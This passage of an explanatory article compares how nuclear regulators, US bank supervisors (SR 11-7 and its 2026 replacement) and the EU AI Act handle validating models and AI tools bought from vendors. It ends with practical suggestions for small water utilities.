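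A US operator also has to determine whether a change to the plant needs the NRC's permission. It does if, for example, the change would more than minimally increase the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions. This test is hard to apply to AI because an operator that can't estimate how often a model fails can't easily show that the increase is minimal. The simplest solution is a safety envelope that keeps the plant safe whatever the model does.

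Canadian operators likewise have to justify their equipment to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission. A national standard, CSA N290.14, covers how to qualify digital hardware and software, including products that a vendor developed for other customers.

The best-known trials have been cautious. In one that ended in 2023, ONR and England's Environment Agency worked with the industry on two possible uses of AI, judging the structural condition of a component and controlling a robot in a confined space. They wanted to find out what a safety case for AI would need, not to approve a product. In 2025 Pacific Gas and Electric was introducing a generative AI tool to help staff find documents at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. The tool doesn't operate the reactor, and staff can check its results against the original documents. Neither case shows whether a regulator would accept an AI model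 in a reactor's safety system.

### Fifteen years of checking bought models at banks

Banks have used statistical models to score borrowers for decades, and many buy them from vendors that closely guard their formulas. In the 1990s, US regulators were writing about how banks should check such models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance known as SR 11-7, which became the standard text on the subject.

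SR 11-7 asked banks to validate the models they bought as well as their own. Under this guidance, the vendor should explain the model's design and intended use, provide test results, and state the model's assumptions and limits. The bank should find out what data the vendor used and how well it represents the bank's own customers. The bank should also record and justify any settings it changes, monitor the results, and plan for the vendor withdrawing the model or going out of business.

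Validation under SR 11-7 had three parts: judging whether the design made sense, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its predictions with what happened. SR 11-7 also called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who understand the model, have no stake in defending it, and have enough authority to get it changed. Banks were to review each model at least once a year.

The regulators knew that vendors would withhold code and formulas. They didn't excuse banks from validation in that case, but expected them to rely more on tests that need only inputs and outputs. Suppose a bank buys a model that predicts loan defaults, and the vendor won't reveal how it works. The bank can proceed like this:

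1. **Change one input at a time.** If raising an applicant's debt lowers the predicted risk, the bank asks why.
2. **Build a simple comparison model.** The bank trains a basic model on its own past loans, has both models score the same 1,000 applicants, and examines the cases where they disagree most.
3. **Compare predictions with outcomes.** If the vendor's model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 2 percent chance of default, about 200 should default. If defaults are independent, 260 would be strong evidence that the model underestimates the risk.
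4. **Limit how the bank uses the model.** If doubts remain, the bank can have staff review large loans, set aside more money for losses, or choose another product.

The third step is less conclusive in a recession, when many borrowers default for the same reason. It also takes time, because the bank has to wait to see who defaults. A simple comparison model can be wrong too, so when the models disagree, the bank learns which cases to investigate but not which model is right.

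On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* says the new guidance keeps the core of the old framework and still covers models from outside suppliers, but lets banks match their checks to the risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin also withdrew older documents, including one from 1997 on credit-scoring models.

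The revised model risk management guidance is a weaker example of a duty to validate than its predecessor, SR 11-7. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". SR 11-7 was also only guidance, but in practice banks expected examiners to hold them to it.

The new text also excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026), so it doesn't cover some of the products that are hardest to validate. A bank that buys an LLM assistant can still use the methods in the 2011 guidance, and has good reason to, because it bears the losses if the assistant is wrong. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has its own model-risk principles for banks, which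 took effect in May 2024 and also cover models bought from vendors.

### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Who produces the evidence | Kind of evidence | Who checks it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI in critical infrastructure | Vendor | Technical documentation, test results, logs and instructions | The vendor; authorities may inspect | Before sale, from 2 December 2027, and after a substantial modification |
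| EU: AI in regulated products, such as lifts | Vendor | The same, as part of the product's safety assessment | A notified body, or the vendor where the law allows | Before sale, from 2 August 2028, and after a substantial modification |
| Nuclear, Britain | Operator, using the vendor's records | A safety case with independent tests | Independent assessors; ONR examines selected cases | Before use and after significant changes |
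| Nuclear, US | Operator or a specialist company | Proof of each characteristic the safety role requires | The operator; NRC inspects and must approve some changes | Before use and before relevant changes |
| Nuclear, Canada | Operator | Safety analysis and qualification records | The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission | At licensing and for significant changes |
| US banks, 2011 to April 2026 | Bank, using the vendor's evidence | Review of the design, monitoring, and predictions compared with outcomes | Independent reviewers at the bank, then examiners | Before use and at least yearly |
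| US banks since April 2026 | Bank | Similar, matched to the risk; generative and agentic AI excluded | The bank; examiners don't criticize non-compliance | As the risk requires |

The EU's approach requires the least work from the buyer, but it relies on the vendor to judge its own product. The nuclear and banking approaches produce evidence about how the buyer uses the product, which a vendor can't fully supply, but they need skilled staff. A water company may have only two engineers for this work, who also maintain its pumps, while a large bank may have a whole department.

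### What a small utility could copy

The utility can adopt effective challenge without hiring anyone. One engineer chooses the product, and another, who had no part in the choice, tries to show that it doesn't work. If the utility has only one engineer, a neighboring utility could lend another and get the same help in return. The reviewer needs the authority to delay the purchase, because otherwise the manager who wants the product can ignore the objections.

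The comparison model can also be very simple. For pump failures, it might be a spreadsheet that flags any pump whose vibration has risen by 50% in a month.

Dedication can keep the work short because the operator checks only the characteristics that the job requires. For the burst detector, these might be reporting a burst within an hour, still working when one sensor fails, and raising an alarm when its data stops. The utility can skip the dozens of other features in the brochure. Utilities that send a vendor a joint questionnaire could also share the follow-up checks, as British nuclear operators do.

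Suppose a utility has ten AI tools and checks each in proportion to the harm it could cause. It might spend five days a year on each of the two that could interrupt the water supply, one day on each of the three that affect maintenance, and an hour on each of the five that only help with office work. That totals about 14 working days a year, which two engineers could manage.

Utilities outside Europe can also benefit from the AI Act. Once the rules apply, a vendor that sells a new high-risk burst detector to critical entities in the EU will have to write instructions stating how accurate and robust the detector was in testing. A water company in Ohio can ask for the same document, which would cost the vendor little to send.
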